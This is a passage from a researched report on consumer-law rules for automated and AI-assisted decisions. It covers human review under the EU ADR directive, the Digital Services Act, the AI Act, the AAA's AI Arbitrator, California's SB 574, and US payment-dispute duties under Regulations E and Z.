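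These duties come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which amends a 2013 directive on consumer ADR. It entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to EAPIL's scholarly commentary *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes*. A directive works through national laws, which member states must adopt by 20 March and apply from 20 September 2028. Until then, buyers and traders have these rights only if their country introduces them early.

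### What counts as deciding

The new Article 5(2)(d) and (e) of the 2013 directive require an ADR entity that uses automated means in its decision-making process to inform the parties of this in advance, clearly and accessibly. The entity must also tell them that they can ask for a natural person from the entity to review the outcome.

The reviewer must meet the same standards as the people who normally decide the entity's cases. They must be independent and impartial, know how consumer disputes are resolved and have a general understanding of law. In a cross-border case, they must also understand the rules that determine which country's law applies.

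Under Recital 21 of the directive, the decision-making process includes anything that influences the outcome or the entity's choice whether to take the dispute, but not purely administrative or technical tasks. The definition therefore covers software that recommends turning a complaint away, but not software that issues a case number. The software doesn't have to be AI, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out, so a fixed rule that rejects late complaints would count too.

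This definition may be wider than the right to a review. The parties can ask for a review of "the outcome of the ADR procedure", and an entity could argue that if it never accepted a complaint, there was no procedure and so no outcome. A buyer could reply that the recital would hardly mention the choice of cases if nobody could challenge it. National laws could settle this by stating that a refusal to take a case is an outcome.

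### The kettle that failed after eight months

Suppose that in late 2028 the Irish buyer's kettle stops heating after eight months, and the shop refuses a remedy because its policy ends at 30 days. An invented ADR entity might handle the dispute as follows:

1. The buyer fills in the entity's online form, having already complained to the shop. (An entity can turn away buyers who haven't tried the trader first.) A notice on the form explains that software helps to select cases and drafts decisions, and that either side can ask for a qualified person to review the outcome.
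2. The software recommends taking the case, and the entity accepts it.
3. The entity invites the trader to take part and sends the same notice. The trader normally has up to 20 working days to answer, or 30 if the entity extends the deadline, and agrees.
4. The software reads both sides' documents and drafts a decision for the trader, because the buyer has not proved that the kettle was faulty at delivery. A case handler approves it.
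5. The buyer asks for a review. The reviewer sees that the draft put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the fault appeared within a year and the trader has no evidence that the kettle was sound. The new decision is a free repair or replacement.

If the draft had favoured the buyer, the trader could have asked for the review, perhaps because the software had overlooked a technician's report that somebody had dropped the kettle.

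In this example, the entity notifies the trader only after accepting the complaint, by which time the software has helped to select it. The entity could publish a general notice on its website, but a trader who doesn't know about the complaint has no reason to look there.

The buyer may not get a working kettle even if the review succeeds. Some ADR entities impose a solution that binds both sides or only the trader, while others propose one that either side can reject. The trader could also have declined the invitation in step 3, unless national law or a contract required participation. If the trader doesn't answer, the entity may treat the silence as a refusal and close the case. Member states will decide what other consequences silence has.

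### A broader right that somebody has to use

In the kettle case, both sides have a right to a review without having to show that the decision affected them significantly, which Article 22 would require. A careful reading of the draft by the case handler would take the decision outside Article 22, but both sides would keep their right to a review because the software would still have influenced the outcome. The trader has this right even though it is a limited company.

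The new right is weaker than Article 22 in one respect. Article 22 prohibits some automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the directive lets an ADR entity use software in every case, and the software's decision stands unless a party objects. To object, the buyer in the example would have to suspect a mistake about the burden of proof, which few buyers have heard of. Some will give up, as Deng and colleagues' simulated customers did when they left before being referred to a manager.

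An entity could reduce this problem by having a person check every decision that goes against a party without a lawyer, or a random sample of all decisions, though the directive requires neither.

### What national laws still have to settle

The directive sets no deadline for requesting a review or completing one. It doesn't state whether the original decision takes effect in the meantime, or whether the parties can add evidence. If the reviewer reverses the decision, it is also unclear whether the party that now loses can ask for another review.

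The directive is equally vague about the reviewer's task. It doesn't require the entity to show the reviewer the software's reasoning, or to choose a reviewer other than the case handler who approved the draft. A reviewer who sees the reasoning can find a specific error, such as the misplaced burden of proof, but may also adopt the software's view of the case. To form an independent view and still find such errors, the reviewer could read the file first and the software's draft afterwards.

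The directive requires the entity to tell the parties in advance that it uses automated means, but not to explain how the software works or why it favoured one side. Without that explanation, a buyer may struggle to decide whether to request a review.

Member states can add stronger protections, so the answers may differ between countries. Recent developments in European Consumer Law's *Reforming Consumer Alternative Dispute Resolution in the EU* (2025), a blog post written before the directive's adoption, warns that consumers' experiences may be inconsistent across the EU. It also says that safeguards such as human review could require substantial resources, and expects smaller or poorer member states to struggle to invest in training and digital tools. An entity that buys software to save staff time will have some reason to make reviews hard to request.

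The directive's largest gap is that it doesn't cover the trader's own refund desk. The shop in the example could have let an AI agent refuse the claim without telling the buyer that an AI agent had made the decision, and the directive would have given the buyer no right to a review until the dispute reached an ADR entity. Few disputes get that far. The EU's online platform for passing complaints to ADR entities processed only about 200 cases a year, according to the same blog post, and the EU closed it in July 2025.

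The directive also covers only disputes between consumers and traders. It excludes disputes between private individuals, such as over the sale of a phone, and disputes between business sellers and marketplaces, although member states may open ADR to the self-employed and very small firms. At least two in five online purchases by EU consumers are from traders based outside the EU. Those traders can now take part in ADR, but only if they and the buyer both request it.

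Consumers who provide personal data instead of money for a digital service can also use ADR. The directive generally requires a trader only to reply to an invitation to participate, and the trader can decline. Portolano Cavallo's *ADR in the digital era*, a law firm's commentary, therefore overstates the duty when it describes free platforms as now "expressly required to participate" in disputes with their users.

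### Listings, accounts and the Digital Services Act

Marketplaces have separate duties under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and breaches of their terms. Under Article 20, users can complain to a platform about its decision to remove or keep content, or to suspend an account. Qualified staff must supervise how the platform handles these complaints, and it may not decide them solely by automated means. Unlike parties before an ADR entity, users don't have to ask for a person to be involved.

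An employee can supervise a decision without making it. A platform might argue that an employee who oversees a batch of AI decisions is supervising each of them, and Article 20 sets no minimum amount of attention per complaint.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The service is free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. Both sides must cooperate in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind them. Article 21 has no rule on automated decisions by the body itself.

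The Act counts businesses as users and counterfeit goods as illegal content. It therefore helps marketplace sellers in some disputes that the ADR directive leaves out, but neither law covers every dispute.

| Dispute | Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | ADR directive |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace removes a seller's listing as counterfeit | Yes | No |
| It suspends the seller's account over such listings | Yes | No |
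| A buyer reports a counterfeit, but the listing stays up | Yes | No |
| A shop refuses a remedy for a faulty kettle | No | Yes, once the case reaches an ADR entity |
| A marketplace rejects a buyer's claim under its guarantee | Probably not | Possibly, if the guarantee is part of the buyer's contract with the marketplace |
| A marketplace takes a refund from a business seller's balance | Probably not | No |

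The last two answers under the Act are "probably not" because a refund decision concerns money owed on a sale, not whether a listing or account may stay up. Recital 11 of the ADR directive supports this reading because it describes Article 21 of the Act as covering disputes about how platforms moderate illegal or harmful content.

A buyer could try to get the refund indirectly. Listings that sell goods in breach of consumer law also count as illegal content, so the buyer could report a kettle listing whose terms unlawfully exclude all claims after 30 days. If the marketplace left the listing up, the buyer could complain and then go to an outside body. But winning would only get the listing removed or perhaps corrected, and the buyer would still have no refund or working kettle.

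*Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere* (Tan, 2026) describes customers stuck with a chatbot after a refused refund or a suspended account, and points to the Act's complaints process as an example for Australia. That process would help customers whose accounts were suspended, but probably not those who want a refund.

### How often Appeals Centre Europe disagrees with platforms

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified outside bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but no dedicated marketplace, so its results are only indirect evidence about disputes over listings. It asks each platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform's decision followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default.

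Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results for April 2025 to March 2026. The percentages in the table are calculated from its counts.

| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 16.7% | 59% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 11.6% | 41% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 71.7% | – |

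Counting defaults as overturned decisions would give a rate of 88%, but in most of those cases nobody at the centre had seen the content. In an earlier statement on its first report, reproduced in TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, the centre counted defaults this way and gave a rate of more than three-quarters for November 2024 to August 2025. Tan repeats that figure without mentioning defaults.

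On the merits, the centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave reported content up and 52% of decisions to remove content. For suspended accounts, the rate was about 35%, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. The cases closest to a marketplace dispute are probably the 100 in which a platform had removed content under its rules on restricted goods and services. The centre disagreed with 65 of those removals.

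Even the 59% is not an error rate for platforms, because people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong. Three civil society groups that report hate speech brought over 1,000 of the cases decided on the merits, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall rate would be roughly 54%. The report also doesn't separate platform decisions made by software from those made by people, so it doesn't show which need correcting more often.

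Users who win often gain little. The centre knew of only a handful of cases from the three groups in which the platform had carried out the centre's decision. When a platform sends no content, the user wins by default but may get nothing. An ADR entity may close a buyer's case if the trader does not respond. In both procedures, the firm can avoid a review of the facts by not cooperating.

### When the AI Act treats ADR software as high-risk

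The EU's AI Act adds duties for the firms that build the software and the entities that use it. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act lists AI for alternative dispute resolution (ADR) as high-risk if two conditions are met. The system must be intended to help an ADR body research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The outcome must also have legal effects for the parties, and an outcome that binds only the trader is sufficient.

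The same drafting tool could therefore be high-risk at a body whose decisions bind traders but not at one that only makes recommendations. Arbitration normally meets the second condition because its awards are binding.

A system stays on the list even if a person approves each decision. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or improve work a person has already finished. A system loses that exemption if it profiles people, as it might if it used a buyer's past complaints to judge their honesty. The Commission treats the guidelines' examples for courts as a guide for ADR too, and the table applies them to an entity whose decisions bind the trader.

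| What the software does | Notice and review under the ADR directive? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Issues case numbers and sends reminders | No | No |
| Sorts complaints by subject | Only if this influences which cases the entity takes or how it decides them | Normally exempt |
| Recommends rejecting a complaint on more than technical grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts a decision for a person to approve | Yes | Yes |
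| Checks a person's finished draft for overlooked facts | Probably, because the person may then change the outcome | Normally exempt |

An ADR entity may still use a high-risk system, but the system must work accurately and as intended, its provider must assess and reduce the risks to people's rights, and a person must be able to oversee it. The provider must also keep monitoring the system after release, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Act's right to an explanation could help a party before a binding ADR entity find out what part the software played, though it doesn't cover ordinary refund desks.

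The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. They show how regulators are likely to read the Act, but only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. The new date for systems on this list is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That is still more than nine months before the ADR directive's rules apply, so a new AI system at a binding ADR entity may have to allow for human oversight before the buyer or the trader has a right under the directive to ask for a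 human review.

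## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

American companies often require their customers to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private judge makes a binding decision. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) reports that in 2019 Imre Szalai found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, is a leading provider of arbitration. In November 2025 it launched the AI Arbitrator, software that analyses a case and drafts the decision, called an award, for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. The software doesn't take consumer cases yet, but the AAA expects it to eventually.

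### From filing to signed award

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, a case proceeds as follows:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI then summarises the whole case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this for the arbitrator.
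4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which the human arbitrator edits. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed, signs it and sends it to the parties.

If the kettle dispute went through this process and the AI overlooked the buyer's photograph, the buyer could point that out when checking the summaries. But if the AI wrongly made the buyer prove that the kettle was faulty at delivery, the buyer would learn of the mistake only from the signed award, because the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft. Under the European right to review, by contrast, the parties ask for a human reviewer after they know the result.

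The arbitrator edits the issues before the AI analyses them, which allows more influence than approving a finished text. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators may still validate the AI's reasoning instead of doing their own, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation. The association says that only the human arbitrator decides the case. However, its page gives no figure for how often arbitrators change a draft, which would be the best evidence of how much they contribute.

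### Training, savings and governance

The American Arbitration Association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). It built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. In Law360 (2025), the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler put the number of awards at about 1,400.

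A system trained this way learns how arbitrators have decided, as eBay's classifier did, and arbitrators can be wrong. Gorer points out that awards are often confidential, so the training set may be selective, and that the system may reproduce any habit arbitrators have of favouring certain contract clauses. Such a habit would matter more in consumer disputes than in disputes between two builders, because the company writes the whole consumer contract.

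The association has given conflicting estimates of the time saved. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association told Bloomberg the system could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40% to 50%. On its own page, the association promises only 20% to 25%, which would cut the same cases to 45–60 days.

The page also lists cost savings of 35% to 45% and attributes its figures to "early results". However, in December 2025, Bates and Torres-Fowler reported that the association expected nearly the same percentage savings. Until the association publishes the number of cases on which the percentages are based, it is safer to treat them as projections.

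The association relies on an internal AI Governance Committee and its own standards, which cover ethics, privacy, accuracy, explainability, accountability and adaptability, according to a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use, Bloomberg Government reported.

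### From construction to commercial cases

The system began with two-party construction disputes in which both sides agreed to a decision on documents alone, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). All other cases stayed in the traditional process. Bates and Torres-Fowler thought these construction disputes were a sensible place to start because they are typically small and fairly standardised, and can be prohibitively expensive to arbitrate.

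In February 2026, the American Arbitration Association's presentation *Practical Exposure to AI* listed commercial cases as a planned addition to the system. *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* reported that the system was still limited to construction cases when it won the award, and that the association expected to expand it later in 2026. According to its web page, the association now offers the system for commercial cases too, again with two parties and no hearing.

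The page doesn't list consumer cases. In February the association told Bloomberg that it expected to expand eventually into areas such as consumer and employment law, but the report gave no date. The association has handled more than eight million cases since 1926, but that total doesn't separate out consumer disputes, so it gives little idea of how many consumers an expansion would affect.

Many refund disputes would suit a process without hearings because their evidence consists of photographs, messages and order records. But Bates and Torres-Fowler note that the construction awards were an unusual resource because arbitrators had made them all without witness testimony. The association would need a similar collection of consumer awards to train the system in the same way.

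### What would change for a consumer

Two builders can decide whether to use the AI Arbitrator after their dispute arises, when they know what is at stake, but a consumer usually accepts arbitration when opening an account. For example, an earlier version of Steam's customer agreement committed the customer and Valve, which runs Steam, to individual binding arbitration of all disputes between them.

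A company could add consent to AI-assisted arbitration to terms like these. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect business contracts to include such clauses, some of which would let each side opt in or out when a case is filed. A company that writes its customers' contracts has less reason to offer that choice. The association requires both parties to agree, but its page doesn't specify when, so a clause the buyer never read might be enough. The association could prevent this by asking consumers again when a dispute arises and keeping the traditional process available at no extra cost.

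The company is also likely to be involved in other cases later, while the buyer probably won't be. Companies typically pay the arbitrators' fees in consumer cases, and critics whom Horton cites have long argued that the prospect of repeat business influences arbitrators. Software earns no income, but the association that designs it still depends on companies choosing its services.

A repeat user can also learn how the software responds. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit a construction case and get a simulated decision based on the AI Arbitrator's reasoning. The law firm Dechert expected a version that also covered commercial disputes to follow in June. If the association offered one for consumer disputes, a shop facing 1,000 similar claims about kettles could test several versions of its standard defence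 and use the most successful in every case. A buyer could use the simulator too, but could apply what they learned to only one case.

Cheaper arbitration would also reduce some of customers' power to force a settlement, though more of them might get a decision. Since 2019, consumers' and workers' lawyers have answered forced arbitration with "mass arbitrations", in which they file thousands of individual claims at once and the company owes a fee for each. If 10,000 customers file claims and the company owes 1,000 dollars in fees per claim (both figures are invented), its bill is 10 million dollars. A 45% saving would cut that to 5.5 million, and removing the human arbitrator could cut it much further. Horton expects this to be a strong reason for companies to automate.

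Gorer worries about a two-tier system in which high-value disputes get a person's full attention and low-value ones go to AI. In a dispute over a 60-euro kettle, however, the realistic alternative to AI is usually no hearing at all. A buyer could reasonably prefer a supervised AI process to that, provided they were free to choose it and had some way to correct a bad award.

The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), the 1925 law that makes American courts enforce arbitration agreements, lets them set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Horton told Bloomberg that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that an invented legal citation would be enough on its own to void an award. A buyer who lost because the arbitrator put the burden of proof on the wrong side therefore probably couldn't get the award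 overturned.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, a Steam customer, asked a court to set aside an award, accusing the human arbitrator appointed through the association of relying on ChatGPT. The case predates the AI Arbitrator.

LaPaglia claimed that Valve had used a monopoly to inflate game prices, and that it had sold him a defective game and refused to refund it. The arbitrator heard his case together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024. The hearing produced a 2,000-page transcript, and the parties filed their last written arguments on 23 December. Fifteen days later the arbitrator issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour.

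LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, gave a federal court in California three grounds for setting the award aside:

- The arbitrator had exceeded his powers by combining the 23 cases, because Steam's agreement allowed this only with everyone's consent.
- He had committed misconduct by refusing to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, which was central to the monopoly claim.
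- He had exceeded his powers by outsourcing his role to AI, although the agreement promised a decision with reasons from "a neutral arbitrator".

For the third ground, LaPaglia's lawyers argued that courts should treat AI like an unauthorised person. Courts had set aside awards when someone other than the appointed arbitrator took part in the decision.

The evidence in the petition was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and had wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The award also contained uncited statements about the games industry that neither side had presented, including one about horror content on the children's platform Roblox. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and the response was that the style suggested AI.

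ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence that the arbitrator used AI, since a person in a hurry can just as easily write awkward and repetitive prose. The uncited statements are better evidence that he went outside the record. They don't show that he used AI, because he could have remembered the information or found it online.

Valve replied that the ChatGPT answer was LaPaglia's only purported evidence. Valve also said that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned his lawyer in the arbitration for filing AI-fabricated citations, and that the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traced the quotation to an editor's note printed with the case.

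On 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered. The case raised no question of federal law, so the court had jurisdiction only if more than $75,000 was at stake, and the sum was too small. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), which tracks coverage of the case, lists nothing after the dismissal. Hardly any refund disputes will reach $75,000, so consumers with similar complaints will mostly have to take them to state courts.

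The petition also alleged that the award never mentioned the defective game. The AI Arbitrator might have prevented that omission, because the parties confirm a summary of their claims before anyone decides them. But if the draft award still left out a claim, only the human arbitrator could notice.

A Canadian court did reach the merits of a similar challenge four months later. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive their decisions. The invented citations were much stronger evidence than LaPaglia offered, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. It would be much harder to detect that an arbitrator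 had adopted an AI's reasoning if the citations were genuine.

### Must an arbitrator be a person?

Suppose that a company removed the human arbitrator entirely and its contract made customers accept the software's decision. Horton argues that the FAA would not require courts to enforce that clause. His argument runs as follows:

1. The Act requires courts to enforce agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration". A process that isn't arbitration, as Congress understood the word in 1925, falls outside it.
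2. The Act's text, structure and history show that arbitration then meant a decision by a person.
3. An agreement to let software decide is therefore not an agreement to arbitrate under the Act.
4. State law fills the gap, so each state can enforce such agreements, prohibit them or set conditions.

Under the FAA, a court would normally have to hold a buyer to the arbitration clause. If Horton is right, a state could refuse to enforce a clause that sends disputes to software alone, and a court could then hear the buyer's case. He prefers this state-by-state approach to a general ban on AI decisions or to giving them the FAA's full protection.

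The law professor Amy Schmitz agreed in comments to Bloomberg that the Act's drafters weren't thinking about robots, but pointed out that the Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. If the parties agreed to a decision by AI, a court might have to respect that choice. Schmitz did not draw that conclusion herself, and considered an award questionable if no person had signed off on it.

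The meaning of "arbitration" is also less settled than Horton's second step requires. The Supreme Court has described it as a private process based on a written contract and consent, before a neutral third party. A company could argue that software can be neutral, and that Congress in 1925 assumed the third party would be human because nothing else was available. Laws often apply to inventions their authors never imagined. Horton's argument is strongest if judges stick to what the word meant in 1925.

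The AI Arbitrator probably satisfies even Horton's definition, because a person issues every award. It is less clear whether it does when the arbitrator signs whatever the software drafts. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect challenges to focus partly on whether the human exercised independent judgment, much as the Amsterdam court asked whether Uber's reviewers had any real influence. A losing party would struggle to prove that the arbitrator did not exercise independent judgment, because the parties never see the draft and can't compare it with the final award. If the association kept every draft and gave it to a court on request, the court could make that comparison.

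### California's ban on delegating decisions

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that prohibits human arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. SB 574 also bars arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties first and, where practical, let them comment. If ChatGPT did supply the Roblox statement, this rule would have required the arbitrator to tell the parties before relying on it.

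It isn't clear whether the AI Arbitrator is still allowed in California. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early draft of the bill would rule it out for arbitrations based in the state. According to Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*, the bill would make it "virtually unusable". The association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

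Legislators later removed several clauses, including one that barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision. This may have changed little, because the basic ban on delegation remains, and the Assembly committee had described the longer list in its analysis as mostly synonyms for that ban. The association can argue that an arbitrator who revises and signs a draft has delegated nothing. A losing party can answer that the AI analyses the issues and weighs the evidence before the arbitrator does, and that both tasks are part of making a decision.

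The new rules for arbitrators contain no penalty for breaking them and no provision that invalidates an award made in breach. To overturn such an award, a buyer would presumably have to persuade a court that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers, as LaPaglia tried to do.

The FAA could also override California's law. The Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with the fundamental features of arbitration, and Horton told Bloomberg that a categorical ban on using AI might do that. His own theory would do little to protect the law. It leaves states free to regulate decisions that software makes alone, but California's law regulates human arbitrators, whom the FAA plainly covers.

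## Duties to investigate a payment dispute and to offer a person

The European rules on automated decisions apply only when software makes or influences a decision, and firms can dispute whether it did. Two other kinds of law do not depend on software's role. American payment law requires banks, card issuers and payment apps to investigate certain disputes, whether an employee or an AI adjudicator does the work. A newer group of laws requires firms to let customers reach a person.

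### Which disputes American banks must investigate

Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts and payment apps, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers both.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, the duty to investigate starts when a customer reports an "error", orally or in writing. Errors include payments the customer didn't authorise, payments of the wrong amount and the bank's own bookkeeping mistakes. The customer has to identify the account and explain as far as possible what went wrong. The report must arrive within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the payment.

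Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include a seller's failure to deliver. If a buyer uses a debit card to pay for a kettle that never arrives, the bank has sent the right amount to the right seller, so the regulation probably doesn't help the buyer.

Regulation Z, in the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, goes further by letting a credit-card customer dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed or that the buyer didn't accept. The rule excludes complaints about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted. A buyer who refused a visibly broken kettle could rely on it, but one who kept the kettle and found the crack later might not be able to, depending on how state law defines acceptance. Credit and debit cards also give people different grounds to dispute a purchase by an AI shopping agent, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed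 Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

### A disputed $300 payment

In this invented example, a customer of a payment app finds that $300 has gone to a stranger and reports it on Monday 1 March 2027. The firm uses an AI system to decide such claims. If the firm took all the time Regulation E allows and then refused the claim, the case would proceed as follows.

| Date | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
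| 1 March | Begin investigating promptly. It may ask for a signed statement but can't wait for it. |
| 15 March (10 business days) | Decide, or credit the $300 provisionally and keep investigating. |
| 17 March | Inform the customer of the provisional credit, which she can spend. |
| 15 April (45 days) | Decide. If it had found an error, it would have one business day to correct it. |
| 20 April | Send a written explanation and tell her that she can request the documents it relied on. |
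| 20 to 27 April | If it takes the $300 back, notify her and honour certain payments from the account for five business days, even if the money is no longer there. |

The firm may hold back up to $50 of the provisional credit in some cases of unauthorised payment. It has 90 days instead of 45 to finish its investigation if the dispute concerns a debit-card purchase from a merchant, a payment from abroad or a new account.

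An AI system could refuse the claim within seconds, and the firm would then never have to advance the $300. Provisional credit protects customers from slow investigations, so as decisions get faster, their protection will depend less on it and more on the quality of the investigation. The regulation requires a firm to investigate before refusing a claim, but not before paying one.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, a firm that has no agreement with whoever received the money can't limit its investigation to the payment instructions if its other records might help. Those records include the account's recent history and how far the recipient is from the places where the customer usually pays. An AI system that checked only whether the password was correct would not meet this standard.

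If the case reaches court, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, puts the burden on the firm to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the firm's AI estimated a 60% chance that she hadn't, the firm should pay.

A customer's right to the documents the firm relied on could be more useful to her than the written explanation. The commentary requires a firm that relied on magnetic tape to convert the data into readable form, for example by printing it and explaining any codes. By the same logic, a customer who lost her dispute because of a fraud score of 83 should get the score and an explanation of what it means. But the rule doesn't address AI, and a firm could argue that a score, or the instructions it gave a language model, isn't a document.

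The firm's explanation may say little more than "We found that you authorised this payment", which gives the customer nothing to correct. Once the firm has met all its duties, it generally doesn't have to have software or a person look again if she reports the same error, even if the refusal was wrong.

### The same $300 on a credit card

Now suppose the customer paid $300 by credit card for a parcel that never came. She must give written notice, again within 60 days of the statement. The card issuer must acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. She gets no provisional credit, but she doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. The issuer can't report her as delinquent for withholding it, or close her account solely because she used this right in good faith.

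Under Regulation Z, an issuer can't refuse a claim of non-delivery unless it investigates and determines that the seller delivered or sent the goods as agreed, so the buyer wins if the evidence is inconclusive. The issuer also can't automatically refuse a claim because the customer didn't supply a police report or another requested item. An AI system that closed every file with a missing form would therefore break the rule. The issuer may end the investigation, however, if it has no other facts to go on.

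An issuer that never sends its reasons generally has to credit the disputed amount. After the deadline, it cannot take back a credit even if new evidence shows that the parcel arrived, unless the seller has also refunded the customer. Few of the other laws on refund decisions impose a financial cost for failing to give reasons.

### What the CFPB found at Cash App

The CFPB's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025) describes how Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, processed claims without investigating them, using templates and simple rules that didn't need AI.

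Block automatically sent template messages to customers who reported an error through the app. In one, it asked for information that Regulation E doesn't require, such as whether the customer had contacted the merchant. If the customer didn't answer, Block either didn't start or didn't finish an investigation. In another, Block said it could do nothing more and would close the case. It also sent bulk messages asking people with old cases whether they still had a problem, which cleared the queue without resolving the disputes.

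When Block did consider a claim, it sometimes refused it because of a single fact, such as that the payment came from a "known device" or that the customer had paid the recipient before. A thief using the customer's stolen phone is also using a known device. The bureau found that Block ignored some customers' own accounts of what had happened and didn't give the required written explanations. Block also failed to provide provisional credit on at least 153,866 claims about unauthorised Cash Card payments that took longer than ten business days to investigate.

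The difficulty of reaching staff led to more fraud. Until February 2021, customers who called the phone number on the card reached a recording. Those who searched online for another number found fake ones posted by fraudsters, who tricked some of them into handing over their accounts.

The order requires Block to pay customers between $75 million and $120 million and to set up 24-hour customer service with live staff, according to the CFPB. A $55 million penalty brings the maximum total to $175 million. The $255 million in Finance Magnates' *CFPB Orders Block to Pay $255 Million for "Compliance and Fraud Failures"* also includes an $80 million settlement with state regulators. Block settled without admitting the findings and said it strongly disagreed with the bureau's "mischaracterizations".

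A similar order looks less likely now. The Trump administration had ended nearly all the bureau's work and tried to fire most of its staff (Reiter, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence*, 2026). By July 2026 the bureau had revived somewhat, but Reiter's examples, closer supervision of small lenders and a rule that makes it harder for immigrants to borrow, don't involve payment disputes. Courts have kept the agency running. In June an appeals court blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of its workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In September a third judge ruled that the attempt to halt its funding was unlawful (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

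Regulations E and Z remain in force, and customers can sue under the statutes they implement. But few people would sue over $300, and an arbitration clause may keep the rest out of court.

### Chargebacks follow different rules

American banks often handle disputes over card purchases through chargeback, which determines whether the bank can recover the money from the seller's side under the card networks' rules. The regulations separately determine what the bank owes its customer, so a bank that loses the chargeback may still owe a refund. The networks' rules can also help customers where Regulation E doesn't, for example when a debit-card purchase arrives broken.

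Neither regulation gives sellers any rights, so a seller who loses a chargeback isn't entitled to the explanation and documents that a refused customer can demand.

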